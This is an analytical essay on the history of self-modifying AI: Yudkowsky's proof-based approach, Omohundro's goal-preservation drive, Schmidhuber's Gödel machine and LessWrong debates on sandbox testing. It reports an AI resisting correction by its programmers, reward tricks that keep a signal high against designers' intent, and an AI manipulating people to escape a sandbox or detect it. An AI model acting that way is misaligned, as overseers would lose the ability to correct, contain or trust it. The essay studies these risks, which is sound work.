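Yudkowsky later abandoned this approach, and his website calls everything he wrote in 2002 or earlier "completely obsolete". He now wanted a formal theory of how a mind could modify itself "deterministically and precisely", including the part that does the modifying. His model was the way engineers verify computer chips, as he wrote in *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk* (Yudkowsky, 2006), a draft chapter for a book published in 2008.

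The reason for the change is the number of times an AI may modify itself in a row. *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues, 2010) restates the argument for an AI that may need to make a million consecutive changes to its code without a single catastrophe. To keep the total risk to 1%, the independent risk per change must be about one in a hundred million. Ordinary testing can hardly show a risk that low, since 95% confidence would require about 300 million independent trials without a failure.

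Formal proof seemed to offer a solution, because a valid proof of ten billion steps is as reliable as one of ten steps. Yudkowsky describes how people and programs verify a chip together. A person chooses the next intermediate result to prove, a complex program searches for a formal proof of it, and a much simpler program checks every step. People alone would overlook an error somewhere in ten billion steps, and the search program alone would have far too many possibilities to try. Together, they made it possible for engineers to build a chip with 155 million transistors that could not be repaired after it left the factory. An AI might combine the abilities of the person and the programs, inventing large changes to itself and checking them with the same reliability. The chapter does not develop this idea further, but it cites Schmidhuber's Gödel machine as a related idea.

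A proof might cover what an AI is trying to do without guaranteeing that nothing will go wrong. The AI's tactics could still fail, and it could learn from the failure. Yudkowsky and colleagues illustrate this with Deep Blue, the program that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov. Nobody could have proved from its code that it would win, but someone inspecting the code might find that it searched for winning positions and not for losing ones.

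The argument also doesn't require the total risk to be zero. The later post *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)* states the requirement more carefully, saying that no rewrite should add a significant independent risk. A 1% chance that the axioms are wrong would still be 1% after a million changes, because all the proofs rely on the same axioms. This answers the objection that certainty is impossible, but if the axioms were wrong, the mistake would affect everything the AI went on to do.

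### How far the chip analogy holds

Chips and programs are alike in the relevant ways. Both consist of many interdependent parts, and code runs on hardware that behaves almost perfectly predictably. But Yudkowsky notes that no general method can predict what an arbitrary program will compute, and that engineers can build chips that multiply correctly only because they choose designs they understand.

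A self-modifying AI might not have such a design. In the same chapter, Yudkowsky writes that early hopes that a trained neural network would turn out to be intelligent were like alchemy. Training has since produced very capable networks, but nobody can read their goals from their parameters the way an engineer can read a circuit diagram. For systems like these, the analogy describes what would be desirable but gives no way to achieve it.

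The specification is a further problem. For a multiplier, it only has to state that the output is the product of any two inputs. It is much harder to specify that a successor has the same goals. If the goals are in a separate file, a program can quickly confirm that the file has not changed. But the file may mention people, for instance, and the rest of the AI's code determines what counts as a person. A change that improves the AI's picture of the world could therefore alter the meaning of its goals without changing the file. The post on tiling agents includes the code that interprets the goals among the parts where an error could be catastrophic.

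Chip makers have had trouble with specifications too. The Spectre attacks, published in 2018, showed that processors that computed the right results could still leak secrets through the timing of work they had done in advance. The usual specification of a processor covered its results but not these side effects. Chip makers also keep their verification tools outside the chip, whereas Yudkowsky wanted a mind that could rewrite the part that does the rewriting, so the checker would change too.

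The analogy therefore works best for small parts with a clear purpose, such as a proof checker or the code that controls access to memory, and it supports requiring proof for those parts. Before anyone can prove that a whole mind has the right goals, someone has to work out what statement to prove.

### Why a system might protect its own goals

A proof shows that a change preserves the system's goals, but it doesn't explain why the system would try to preserve them. Omohundro (2008) argued in *The Basic AI Drives* that nearly all advanced systems would do so. He used "drive" to mean a tendency that will be present unless the designers counteract it. He expected self-improving systems to express their goals as a utility function, a rule that assigns a number to each outcome, and to protect this function from change.

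The argument is short. Suppose a system has utility function U and considers replacing it with another function, V. It uses U to make the decision, because U is the function it has now. A successor that pursues U will, as far as the system can foresee, do at least as well by U as an equally capable successor that pursues V:

E[U | successor pursues U] ≥ E[U | successor pursues V]

Self-Aware Systems' *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013), a post from Omohundro's company, describes a chess robot that will resist being made to value checkers too, because it would then play less chess. Suppose it expects to play 100 games of chess as it is and 60 after the change. Its present utility function places no value on checkers, so it counts the change only as a loss of 40 games. Yudkowsky and colleagues use Gandhi as a human example. He would refuse a pill that made him want to kill people,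 because he knows that he would then kill them.

Omohundro describes cases where the conditions for the inequality fail because storing or revealing the utility function has effects of its own, apart from the actions it leads the system to take. Storage takes resources, so a system with very few might discard the parts of the function it never expects to use. A system under threat might change its utility function to value revenge and let its enemy inspect the code, because an enemy who expects revenge may not attack.

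The argument also depends on how the system evaluates its future. Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) formalised Omohundro's reasoning in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*. They found that the ability to self-modify is harmless only if the agent foresees the consequences of changing itself and judges the future by its current utility function. An agent that used its future utility function would have an incentive to adopt one that gives a very high score for doing nothing. Designers therefore have to build in goal protection correctly.

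Goal protection preserves bad goals as well as good ones. The chess robot would resist its own programmers if they discovered a mistake and tried to correct it. In Yudkowsky's 2001 design, by contrast, the AI was to keep open the interface through which people could change it. A drive like the one Omohundro described helps with the long chain of rewrites only if the utility function was right at the start or includes a reason to accept correction.

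Salib (2026), in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, argues that self-improvement is much less likely than most accounts of AI risk assume. An AI that cannot be sure of its successor's goals has the same reason to fear a more capable successor as people have to fear a more capable AI, and this might stop the chain of self-improvement. That would give people some protection, but only until the AI can reliably pass on its goals, harmful or otherwise.

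### Hall's doubts about improvement in isolation

The seed AI writings mostly describe one system working on its own code, with its programmers' help and eventually without it. J. Storrs Hall, a computer scientist and the author of *Beyond AI* (2007), doubted that this was a realistic way to improve. In a journal article that year, he noted that researchers had tried for half a century, without success, to build programs that learn and improve indefinitely, and that critics called the idea the "bootstrap fallacy". He also thought many stories of sudden takeoff were circular, because they give the AI superhuman abilities at the start of the process that is supposed to produce them.

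In 2008 he added an economic argument. A new AI that tried to improve its hardware, software and supplies by itself would be competing with the whole world's engineers. It would do better to specialise in whatever it does best, sell that, and buy the rest in a market where products keep getting better. Suppose the AI is as productive as one good research group among ten thousand. Alone, it gets the improvements that one group can make. If it trades, it also benefits from the work of the other 9,999. (The economist Robin Hanson pressed related objections in a debate that Hanson and Yudkowsky (2013) published as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*.)

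EURISKO's history supports Hall's view, since the program depended on Lenat for new slots and regular pruning. But his economic argument assumes that the AI does only a small part of the world's research. The argument is weaker if someone can run thousands of copies, or if the AI becomes much better than everyone else at improving AI. It also leaves the problem of deciding which changes to accept unsolved, or makes it slightly worse, because an AI that buys a component has to decide whether to install code that somebody else wrote, perhaps with different goals and without showing how it works.

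## The Gödel machine, which rewrites only what is proved useful, 2003–2012

*Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes a program that may rewrite any part of itself, including the part that decides on rewrites, but only after proving that the rewrite will be useful. The program is named after the logician Kurt Gödel, who in 1931 constructed a mathematical statement about its own unprovability. Schmidhuber used the same kind of self-reference to let a program reason about its own code.

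In the 1990s, Schmidhuber and his colleagues had built learners that changed their own learning rules, and a procedure that periodically undid every change that had not led to faster gains in reward. This procedure could judge changes only by their record so far. It also could not compare two long-term strategies by trying both, because the first trial would use up the learner's only lifetime. A proof about the strategies' future results can sometimes show which is better in much less time than a trial.

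### The parts of the machine

The hardware runs once, for T steps. At step t, its memory is a string of bits s(t), and the world outside is in some state Env(t). A fixed rule F determines the next contents of the memory:

s(t) = F(s(t − 1), Env(t − 1))

The memory contains a clock, the latest input, the current output and the running software, p. The memory need not belong to a conventional computer. *Ultimate Cognition à la Gödel* (Schmidhuber, 2009) allows for a neural network, in which case the initial software may be a pattern of activity.

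The initial software, p(1), has two parts. A problem solver, e(1), deals with the outside world from the start and can be any existing learning method. A proof searcher runs beside it and looks for useful rewrites. Muehlhauser (2013), in *Bas Steunebrink on Self-Reflective Programming*, interviewed a researcher in Schmidhuber's group who was trying to build the machine. Steunebrink calls the two parts Solver and Searcher, and adds a Scheduler that divides computing time between them. The Searcher can read and rewrite all three.

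The designers also supply a utility function. In Schmidhuber's main example, it is the total reward that the machine can expect from now until the end of its life:

u(s, Env) = E[r(t) + r(t + 1) + … + r(T) | s, Env]

Here r(t) is the reward, a number included in the input at step t, and E is the expected value. Because the sum ends at T, time spent searching for proofs leaves less time to collect reward. Designers could choose another function, such as the worst-case reward, if they can write it in the machine's formal language.

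### What the axioms describe

The machine needs axioms about itself and its surroundings to prove anything about its future. The hardware axioms describe how each instruction changes the memory. In one of Schmidhuber's examples, a 64-bit counter goes up by one at each step unless the program jumps elsewhere. The reward axioms give the costs of computing and acting, and the value of particular inputs. The environment axioms restrict how the world may respond to the machine's outputs. They can range from the assumption that responses follow some computable probability distribution to a complete forecast.

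Other axioms cover arithmetic, probability and string handling, and a separate one covers the utility function. The last group describes the initial contents of the memory, including p(1), so the software has to contain a description of itself. It can avoid an endless series of nested descriptions by using a technique programmers have long known. A program can print its own full text if it stores a template once and uses it twice, as instructions to follow and as data to copy.

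### How the searcher builds a proof

The searcher does not write proofs directly. It runs many small programs, called proof techniques, which write them. A short technique can produce a very long proof, for example by repeating a pattern of steps. Techniques can read the machine's memory, do arithmetic in a scratch area and use six special instructions:

| Instruction | Effect |
|---|---|
| get-axiom | Adds an axiom to the current proof |
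| apply-rule | Applies a rule of inference to two earlier theorems and adds the result |
| delete-theorem | Removes a theorem to free memory |
| state2theorem | Adds an observed fact about the memory as a theorem |
| set-switchprog | Names a piece of the scratch area as the candidate replacement program, *switchprog* |
| check | Tests whether the last theorem justifies running *switchprog* |

A technique has no other way to change the proof. If it tries to apply a rule that does not fit, the machine stops it. Every proof that reaches the check is therefore valid and needs no separate verification.

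The instruction state2theorem is unusual for a proof system because it adds facts that the machine has observed rather than derived. This is useful because running a program is sometimes the quickest way to learn its output. Suppose a proof technique uses the instruction at step 7,770,000 to read bits 6 to 9. The resulting theorem might state that those bits were 1001 at step 7,775,555, because reading them takes time. The instruction adds no theorems about parts of the memory that change because the machine is reading them.

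### The target theorem

The search ends when a technique proves a statement of this form, which Schmidhuber calls a target theorem:

u[s(t₁) with switchbit = 1, Env(t₁)] > u[s(t₁) with switchbit = 0, Env(t₁)]

The switchbit is a single bit of memory that starts at 0. If it is 1 at time t₁, *switchprog* takes over, and if it is 0, the current software keeps running and searching for other replacements. The theorem to be proved is that switching at t₁ has higher expected utility than continuing the search.

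The time t₁ must be in the future, because checking and switching take time. When *check* finds a target theorem, it calculates whether it can still set the switchbit before t₁. If so, it sets the bit, waits until t₁ has passed and starts *switchprog*, which cannot start any other way. *switchprog* may then rewrite anything except a few parts reserved for the hardware, such as the clock.

The machine can replace any part of its software, including its axioms, proof searcher and utility function, whereas Lenat locked one layer of EURISKO. But a new utility function has to be better according to the old one. Schmidhuber uses this rule to answer the worry that the machine might adopt a function that promises huge rewards for nothing. The rule amounts to the argument for goal protection that Omohundro published five years later, built into the machine's procedure for accepting rewrites.

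The rule preserves the formula for utility but not the purpose the designers had in mind. If the formula adds up a reward signal and the machine can prove that some trick will keep the signal high, the target theorem supports adopting the trick. Schmidhuber mentions environments where the best policy is to repeat one rewarding action forever, as quickly as possible. In such environments, the machine may delete most of its software, including the proof searcher. EURISKO's credit-taking heuristic, H59, would pass the test if the designers had defined utility as credit.

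### In what sense a rewrite is optimal

Schmidhuber's main result, the global optimality theorem, states that any rewrite the machine carries out is "globally optimal". The proof takes only a few lines. The target theorem states that switching now has higher utility than keeping the present software running, and the utility of keeping it running already includes the value of any better replacement it might find later. If waiting for one of those were worth more, switching now would not have the higher utility, and the machine could not prove from consistent axioms that it did.

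A person looking for a job faces a similar choice. It makes sense to accept an offer, even if better jobs exist, when it is worth more than continuing to look, given the offers that might still come and the cost of waiting for them. Similarly, a modest rewrite can be optimal because a better one would take too long to find, or because the new program can go on searching.

The same reasoning covers later rewrites. The utility of switching includes the effects of any changes the new software will go on to make to itself, so a single proof covers the whole chain of changes, and Schmidhuber's design needs no separate level of checking for each generation. But a proof about the new software may then have to establish something about proofs which that software has not yet found. Löb's theorem, which limits what a consistent system can prove about its own reliability, makes this difficult.

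The theorem assumes only that the axioms are consistent, which is enough if "optimal" means optimal according to the axioms. The axioms must also be true to guarantee that a rewrite is optimal in the actual world, and consistent axioms can be false. If they wrongly state that pressing a lever earns 3 points, the machine may prove that it should press the lever for its entire lifetime.

The result also depends on the machine finding a proof. A machine that never proves a target theorem still satisfies the result, but it makes no improvements and runs its initial solver until the end, more slowly than it would without a proof searcher.

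### A faster routine that pays for its proof

Schmidhuber says the proof might be easy if a machine finds a way to double the speed of one of its subroutines and installing the change takes a negligible part of its lifetime. The machine only has to prove which utility is higher, without calculating either exactly. The numbers below, which are not his, illustrate what such a proof has to cover.

Suppose a machine runs for 1,000,000 steps and earns 1 point per task, with partial credit for unfinished tasks. A task takes 100 steps, of which a sorting routine uses 80. The solver gets half the machine's steps and the proof searcher gets the other half. By step 200,000 the machine has 1,000 points and a candidate replacement that sorts twice as fast, so a task takes 60 steps. The replacement also ends the proof search and gives the solver all remaining steps. Any replacement takes 800 steps to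 install, and the axioms imply that no program can do a task in fewer than 60 steps.

If the machine switches now, it has 799,200 steps left for tasks and earns another 13,320 points. If it never switches, it earns another 4,000. For the target theorem to hold, switching now must also be better than switching later. This is simple to show here because nothing the machine finds later can work faster or take less time to install, and while it waits, it earns one point every 200 steps instead of one every 60.

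The rewrite also makes up for the time spent searching. The machine earns 14,320 points in total, compared with 10,000 if it had spent its whole life on tasks with the old routine. It still comes out ahead if the proof arrives before about step 570,000. But the target theorem compares only what happens after t₁, so the machine would switch even if the proof arrived at step 900,000, when its total could reach only about 6,150. The proof would still justify the rewrite at that point, although the machine would have earned more by never searching.

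The proof in this example depends on the lower limit of 60 steps. Without that limit, the old searcher might be about to find a program that does a task in 10 steps, and a replacement that ends the search would miss it. To prove the target theorem, the machine would have to show that no such discovery was near. Keeping the proof searcher in the new software avoids some of this difficulty, but the new search then starts 800 steps late, and the machine has to prove that the gains in the meantime make up for the delay. Justifying a local improvement in speed can therefore require a proof about everything the machine would otherwise have discovered.

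### The cost of the search, and Hutter's fixed searchers

Schmidhuber's initial searcher assigns each proof technique a probability, usually lower for longer programs, and works in phases. In phase i, it runs every technique with a probability of at least 1/2ⁱ. Each technique runs for 2ⁱ times its probability, measured in steps, so one with probability 1/1,024 gets one step in phase 10 and 1,024 steps in phase 20. The search requires no advance information about which techniques will work or how long they will take.

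If a technique with probability P could find the proof in n steps, the whole search takes at most a fixed multiple of n/P steps. Computer scientists often ignore constant factors such as 1/P when they compare algorithms, and by that standard the search is as good as any. But 1/P can be enormous. If a technique consists of 30 instructions, with 16 equally likely choices for each, 1/P is about 10³⁶. At a billion steps a second, the search could take around 10¹⁹ years just to start running it.

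After a success, the searcher can spend half its time on techniques that build on the one that worked and the other half on new ones. Proofs may also lead to rewrites of the searcher, which could remove part of the slowdown. This ability to rewrite the searcher is the main difference from two earlier methods by the computer scientist Marcus Hutter.

Hutter's HSEARCH takes a precisely defined problem and searches proofs in order of length for programs that provably solve it within a known time. It spends most of its time running the best program found so far. Its total running time is that of the fastest program that provably solves the problem, multiplied by a factor just above 1, plus a constant that does not depend on the input. His AIXI(t,l) does something similar for an agent that seeks reward. Before it acts, it examines every proof up to L bits long, which takes time proportional to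 L·2ᴸ. For L = 100, this is about 10³² steps.

HSEARCH and AIXI(t,l) cannot reduce these delays because their proof searchers are fixed code. Schmidhuber says the slowdowns hidden in such methods typically far exceed a factor of 10¹⁰⁰⁰. HSEARCH may also prove more than it needs to, because it looks for programs that are correct on all inputs even when the user cares about only one. A Gödel machine could start with AIXI(t,l) as its solver and replace it early. For example, if the axioms make it easy to prove that pressing a lever is the best action, the machine can stop the long preparation and start pressing the lever.

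The Gödel machine gains this advantage only after it first proves that a rewrite is useful. Until then, it uses its initial searcher, which has the same kind of hidden constant as Hutter's methods. Schmidhuber ended his paper by asking which useful theorems to add as initial axioms so that the machine wouldn't have to prove them.

### Steunebrink's virtual machine

In 2011, Steunebrink and Schmidhuber reported a virtual machine, a simulated computer, that could run the first self-referential code for a Gödel machine. They described a family of possible implementations that differ in how they search for proofs, and wrote a further paper on implementation in 2012. By October 2013, when Muehlhauser interviewed him, Steunebrink considered one technical problem solved, that of letting a running program inspect and change itself at any moment.

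His system, Sleight, divides a program's operation into very small blocks and allows interruptions between them. On an ordinary desktop computer, this gives a program about 50 million chances a second to look at its own state. The program can read and change its source code, its variables and the record of which functions are waiting for others to finish. It can easily cripple itself but cannot crash the virtual machine.

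Sleight gave a program the access that a Gödel machine needs, but it did not supply the proofs. Steunebrink was still working on describing the system's operating rules in a form that a program inside it could reason about. These rules, which he called extremely simple, correspond to Schmidhuber's hardware axioms, and the machine can't prove anything about its rewrites without them. He also did not know how well existing theorem provers would work. These normally rely on the assumption that their subject does not change, but here the subject would include the prover itself as it ran with limited time and memory. He named Löb's theorem as another possible obstacle. He described no rewrite that the system had proved useful and then carried out.

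Steunebrink thought that people might have to raise Gödel machines much as they raise children, with regular tests and corrections. He did not expect that anyone could program one, start it and wait for results. He was also working on AERA, an architecture meant to grow from a small seed program under supervision. Later projects have kept the name "Gödel machine" but relaxed Schmidhuber's requirement of proof. The Darwin Gödel Machine tests its rewrites, and Statistical Gödel Machines rely on statistical evidence.

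### Useful changes may have no proof

Gödel showed that any consistent formal system with enough arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable, provided that a program can list its axioms. There may therefore be useful rewrites that the machine can never prove useful. Rice's theorem, which seems to make matters worse, states that no program can decide, for every program, whether what that program computes has a given property, unless all programs have the property or none do.

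Schmidhuber accepts that the machine will ignore improvements it cannot prove useful. He replies that Rice's theorem concerns all programs and infinitely many inputs, while a real machine needs proofs only about particular rewrites and a limited lifetime. This is a good answer, since one can prove a sorting routine correct without a method for judging every program. He adds that if a rewrite cannot be proved useful, "then humans cannot do much either".

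That last reply is weaker, because people often accept changes without a proof. Google's engineers adopted their new sorting routine after benchmarks and repeated tests, and it saved time. If they had required a proof that it would make the company better off, they might still not have adopted it.

The machine can still make some use of tests, however. It can run an experiment, record the result as a theorem with state2theorem, and prove that a rewrite has higher expected utility given that result. Schmidhuber expects it to conduct experiments whenever it can prove that they are worth running. This requires the designers to supply axioms that connect test results with future performance, so they have to state as explicit assumptions about probabilities what people would simply follow as a rule of thumb.

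### Proofs are expensive to find

Another objection is that automatic theorem proving is very hard. Schmidhuber answered that important results such as the four-colour theorem already depended heavily on computer proofs, and that existing provers did not use his proof techniques. But people had done much of the work on the four-colour theorem by reducing it to a finite list of cases. A statement about the rest of a machine's lifetime in an uncertain world may have no such reduction.

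Michael Zhang, a PhD student in Toronto, writes in his notes that assuming a searcher able to compute expected utility "almost feels like cheating". In his view, if a Gödel machine would amount to general AI, building one must be as hard as building general AI. A programmer could write the searcher, and it only has to compare utilities, not compute them. The problem is its speed, because a searcher that found useful proofs within a reasonable time would already need much of the intelligence that the machine was supposed to acquire by rewriting itself.

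The machine may still be able to prove that small rewrites are useful. Schmidhuber imagines a robot that finds its fridge empty at 8 p.m., half an hour before the shops close. It has no time to work out the best route, but it may be able to prove that leaving now is better than staying hungry, and plan the details later. He also allows a weaker target theorem, with ≥ in place of >, so that the machine accepts any change it can prove will not make things worse. This allows more rewrites, including some that bring no benefit.

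### The axioms about the world may be false

Schmidhuber argues that formal proof can work in an uncertain world, because the axioms can include probability theory and researchers regularly prove things about methods that deal with chance. The axioms can also allow for unreliable hardware, in which case theorems hold only with a certain probability.

This answers the objection that proof requires certainty, but the probabilities still come from the axioms. If designers make weak assumptions to be safe, the machine may be able to prove very little. For example, if the axioms allow many possible worlds and the target theorem has to hold in all of them, a single world in which the new program does badly is enough to block the rewrite. Designers can avoid this by giving the worlds different weights or excluding some, but either choice may be wrong.

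A false axiom is especially dangerous if it states a certainty rather than a probability. Suppose the axioms rule out an input that then arrives. Once state2theorem has recorded the input, the proof contains a contradiction, so the machine could prove anything, including a target theorem for a program that erases its memory. Schmidhuber notes that probabilistic axioms avoid some of these problems, because an unlikely event does not contradict a prediction that it was unlikely. But then no contradiction reveals the error, and unless the axioms allow the machine to learn from such surprises, it may go on producing valid proofs from false assumptions about the world.

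### The equivalence claimed in 2026

Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026), in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, connect the Gödel machine with a different account of self-improvement. They conjecture that a system can keep improving itself without outside help only if it can introspect, meaning simulate its own code for a limited number of steps and use the result to choose a change. They call this requirement the introspection threshold. The evidence they review does not establish that current language models have crossed it.

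Their construction starts from a theorem by the logician Stephen Kleene. He proved that for any procedure that turns one program into another and always finishes, some program behaves exactly like its own transformed version. Zhang and his co-authors choose a procedure that simulates a program for up to T steps, evaluates the simulation and modifies the program accordingly. Kleene's theorem then guarantees that some program does this to its own code.

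They also prove that introspective programs, if they are "aligned", are equivalent to Gödel machines, meaning that both make the same sequence of rewrites and behave identically between rewrites. In an aligned program, Schmidhuber's proof searcher proposes changes, and the evaluator accepts a change only when the simulation contains a valid proof of his target theorem. The two systems therefore accept the same changes by definition. The result shows that a Gödel machine fits into Kleene's framework, but not that an AI able to simulate itself would have a Gödel machine's guarantees.

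Zhang and colleagues carry over the optimality result under the same assumptions, that the axioms are consistent and that the machine can state its utility function formally. The threshold remains a conjecture. Elsewhere they write that an introspective self-improver inevitably gives up global optimality and approaches it only as the simulated time T grows without limit. This seems to conflict with their theorem, which gives aligned programs globally optimal rewrites for any T. The two statements agree only if the first is about programs that judge a change by limited simulation rather than by proof. Those programs would include any language model that tests its own changes.

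## The case for testing a new version in isolation, 2009–2016

The Gödel machine accepts a rewrite only with a proof, and the proofs are hard to find. Testing the new version in isolation is easier. People on LessWrong argued about this after a programmer with the username cousin_it posted *Let's reimplement EURISKO!* (2009). He complained that nobody had reproduced Lenat's results in almost thirty years, and proposed that the site's readers rebuild the program as open source.

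### The quarrel over rebuilding EURISKO

Yudkowsky opposed the idea and was glad that the source code was not public. A safe AI, he wrote, needs precise self-modification, which in turn needs a precise theory of the intelligence that does the modifying, something like present-day probability theory and decision theory but more powerful and general. EURISKO threw together whatever worked, and he called this "a path that leads to shattered planets" if anyone followed it far enough. He worried because he didn't know how many steps separated an impressive program of this kind from a disastrous one, though he didn't claim that EURISKO itself had gone that far.

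Several people doubted that theory could come before trial. One knew of no major program that had been written in full before it was first compiled. Another mocked trial and error as building a flapping machine and hoping it flies, and someone replied that this was more or less how people had arrived at aeroplanes. (The Wright brothers did something in between, testing about two hundred model wings in a wind tunnel before they built their 1903 aeroplane.) The comparison with aeroplanes supports trial as a way of finding designs that work, but it doesn't answer Yudkowsky, who was worried about a failure that would kill people other than those running the trial.

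The commenter rwallace objected instead that recursive self-improvement was "a figment of our imaginations". He argued that any important AI program is already the best work of skilled programmers, so the program would have to be at least as clever as they are to improve on it substantially. Self-improvement could therefore contribute nothing until somebody had reached human-level AI by other means. Hall had drawn a related distinction in a 2007 article. If people can eventually build an AI as intelligent as a person, that AI could presumably build another of the same level, but it doesn't follow that either the people or the AI could go on improving without limit.

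The argument about programmers is weaker than it looks, because a program can be worse than its programmers overall and still find improvements they missed by trying far more candidates. EURISKO's fleets are an example, though rwallace answered that winning a game was machine learning, not self-improvement. He would use the term "self-improvement" only if a program developed a substantial body of code useful outside games.

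### Version N builds version N+1

A third commenter suggested that the AI, version N, should write version N+1, check the new code for bugs, test the parts and perhaps the whole on a virtual machine, and only then shut itself down and start the successor. If Lenat could see that EURISKO was going wrong and fix it, the commenter argued, then version N could do the same for version N+1 before the change-over, since a program could run any method that people have for telling an improvement from a bug.

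That last step assumes that somebody can write the method down. Lenat used his own judgement to prune EURISKO and never turned it into a procedure. If version N were worse than Lenat at detecting tricks like that of H59, the credit-taking heuristic, it would install them.

rwallace had already thought of testing new versions in a sandbox. He found it promising for many purposes, but not for this one, and his reason was a regress. The main ability to test in version N+1 is its ability to create version N+2. Creating N+2 includes testing it, and testing it means finding out whether it can create N+3, and so on. Version N would never finish the test.

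The other commenter replied that abilities are correlated, so version N can test version N+1 on tasks that don't involve version N+2. N can ask N+1 to write programs that N finds hard to write but can check. It can also give N+1 puzzles that it suspects a smarter system could solve, as long as N would recognise a right answer.

The reply works because many problems are much harder to solve than to check. Finding the factors of 8,051 by hand can take dozens of divisions, but checking that they are 83 and 97 takes one multiplication. For numbers of several hundred digits, no known method can find the factors on an ordinary computer in a reasonable time, but checking them is still quick. Version N could therefore set a hundred problems it cannot solve and mark the answers correctly.

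This solves the problem of the endless chain but leaves a smaller one. Besides writing programs, N+1 will have to decide which later changes to accept, and that is harder to check. Version N could plant faults in twenty out of a hundred programs and count how many N+1 finds. But N can plant only kinds of fault that have already been identified, and the dangerous ones are likely to be those that nobody thought of.

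Ability to program and ability to judge may even move in opposite directions. If each version wrote better code than the last but overlooked twice as large a share of harmful changes, starting from 1%, the system would overlook 64% of them after six replacements, even though its programming scores had risen each time. Whether this would happen depends on how closely the two abilities are linked. The commenter gave no measurement of that link and observed only that the environments people live in are regular enough for success on a few tasks to predict success on many others.

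Goals are even harder to test this way. In another comment thread on *Let's reimplement EURISKO!*, a commenter wrote that "no amount of demonstrated good behavior can be trusted" in an AI whose workings can't be verified by proof. The behaviour might be insincere, or sincere but badly mistaken, or the AI might have a flaw that distorts its goals only after several more rewrites. This is a serious objection when the successor makes plans. Version N can test how well the successor factors large numbers, but the test doesn't show what the successor will use that skill for. As a general rule the claim is too strong, because a sorting routine has no motive to behave well only while someone is watching.

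Fixed tests also have a practical limit, because once every candidate solves all the problems, the scores no longer show which candidate is best. Cambridge Machine Learning Systems Lab's *Who evaluates the evaluator* (2026) describes the Red Queen Gödel Machine, a system in which the evaluation becomes harder as the agent improves. The name comes from the biologist Leigh Van Valen's 1973 proposal that species evolve against one another and not towards a fixed standard of fitness. Harder tests keep the scores informative, but somebody then has to decide whether the new test is a good one, which brings back a milder form of the regress that the 2009 reply removed from the agent.

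### What counts as an improvement depends on the world

rwallace also argued that no program can tell an improvement from a bug by examining itself, because what counts as an improvement depends on the world as well as on the program. He conceded that if a programmer can formally specify an indexing routine, a program can look for faster versions and prove that they meet the specification, and he was working on such tools himself. But nobody can formally specify an intuitive user interface, because whether it is intuitive depends on its users, who are outside the program.

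One answer was that some useful tasks connect a program to the world and are still easy to score. Predicting future sensor readings from past ones, for example, can be judged on time, memory and accuracy alone. Another answer was that nobody expected an AI to improve just by thinking, since it could also learn from its surroundings.

rwallace's argument therefore succeeds against pure introspection and says little against testing. What it does show is that a test has to include a sample of the world in which the program will work. For EURISKO's fleets this was easy. The tournament was, in his words, "fully captured by a set of rules", so a simulated battle was nearly as good as a real one. The circuits were a different matter, because a simulation of charges moving through materials leaves out whatever its authors did not know about the materials. How much an isolated test is worth depends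 on how much of the relevant world its designers can put inside.

### Measuring a version and limiting the harm

Testing a new version in isolation allows a fair measurement, with the old and new versions running under the same conditions, and limits the damage if the new version fails. For a sorting routine, these two aims don't conflict. If the routine crashes on a virtual machine, nobody loses any data, and the crash is as informative as it would have been on a real one.

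For a more capable system, measuring performance accurately conflicts with limiting harm. The measurement is better when the test closely resembles real use, with real data, real users and a network connection, but the system can do less harm when it can reach fewer of these. One commenter thought that sandboxing untrusted code was easy, and that the only difficulty was keeping the code from detecting the sandbox. That difficulty matters here because testers want to observe how the system runs normally.

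He made this remark in defence of a plan for an AI that does nothing but mathematics. The AI would receive a theorem and return a proof or a refutation. Its operators would reset its memory after every run, so that it could not accumulate information, and would run it on a virtual machine whose software they had proved correct. Critics answered that people would be tempted to adapt the design to less restricted subjects, and that an output might conceal the code of another AI. The plan is still plausible because a simple program can check a proof whatever its origin. It works because mathematics needs almost nothing from outside the box, so good behaviour there would be weak evidence about an AI meant to run a power station.

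In a later exchange in the thread about stronger systems, somebody proposed building a secure sandbox before anything else. Somebody replied that no sandbox is secure if people can communicate with the AI inside, because a sufficiently intelligent AI could manipulate them, and cited an experiment in which Yudkowsky played an AI in a text conversation and tried to talk another person into letting it out. A sceptic pointed out that Yudkowsky had never released the transcripts. Another commenter compared a person to a safe with 10¹⁰ combinations, arguing that the AI would need information about the particular combination as well as intelligence to open it.

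The defender of the sandbox then dropped the idea of conversing with the AI. Instead, he would put it through a series of artificial universes with harder and harder problems, none of them related to human physics or evolution. People would review its solutions between rounds and shelve any version that had learned too much. His opponent thought that this added almost no protection, because the AI would either be too weak to be dangerous without a sandbox or so strong that nobody should rely on one.

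That choice leaves out most of the programs that anyone has had to test. A faulty program can delete files or overload a network without any intelligence, and a sandbox stops it very well. The opponent's case holds only for an AI that actively looks for a way out, which is also why Yudkowsky had rejected sandboxes for his wisdom tournaments. The defender cannot let out zero bits of information and still get a measurement, because even a pass or fail result is one bit per trial.

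Isolation also ends when the new version takes over, so a fault that the test missed will do its damage outside unless somebody keeps restrictions in place. The question of how much risk to accept for a trial came up again in *All of rwallace's Comments + Replies*, a page that collects his contributions to LessWrong. By then he was arguing that nobody can work out how to build an AI by reasoning alone, or verify an inscrutable program after it is written, any more than they can with other complex software. SarahNibs, another user, answered with invented odds for two plans. The cautious plan has a 1% chance of working and kills nobody on the way. The bold plan has a 10% chance of working if it is completed, but a 95% chance of killing everyone before then, so its overall chance of success is 0.5%.

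rwallace replied that the chance of designing an AI entirely by armchair thought was zero, which would reverse the result. Both had the logic right, and neither had evidence for the numbers. The example does show why ordinary habits of software testing may not carry over. They assume that a failed trial costs less than the knowledge it brings.

### What a run of passes proves

In the 2009 thread, a commenter asked how anyone can know that something that has worked 15 times will work a 16th. He answered that each trial makes one's model of the thing more precise. Statistics can quantify that precision.

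Suppose that the new version fails in a share p of all cases and that the trials are independent. The chance that it passes n trials in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The larger p is, the less likely an unbroken run becomes, so one can look for the value of p at which the run would have had only a 5% chance:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

The natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3, and for small p the logarithm of 1 − p is close to −p. This gives

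p ≈ 3/n

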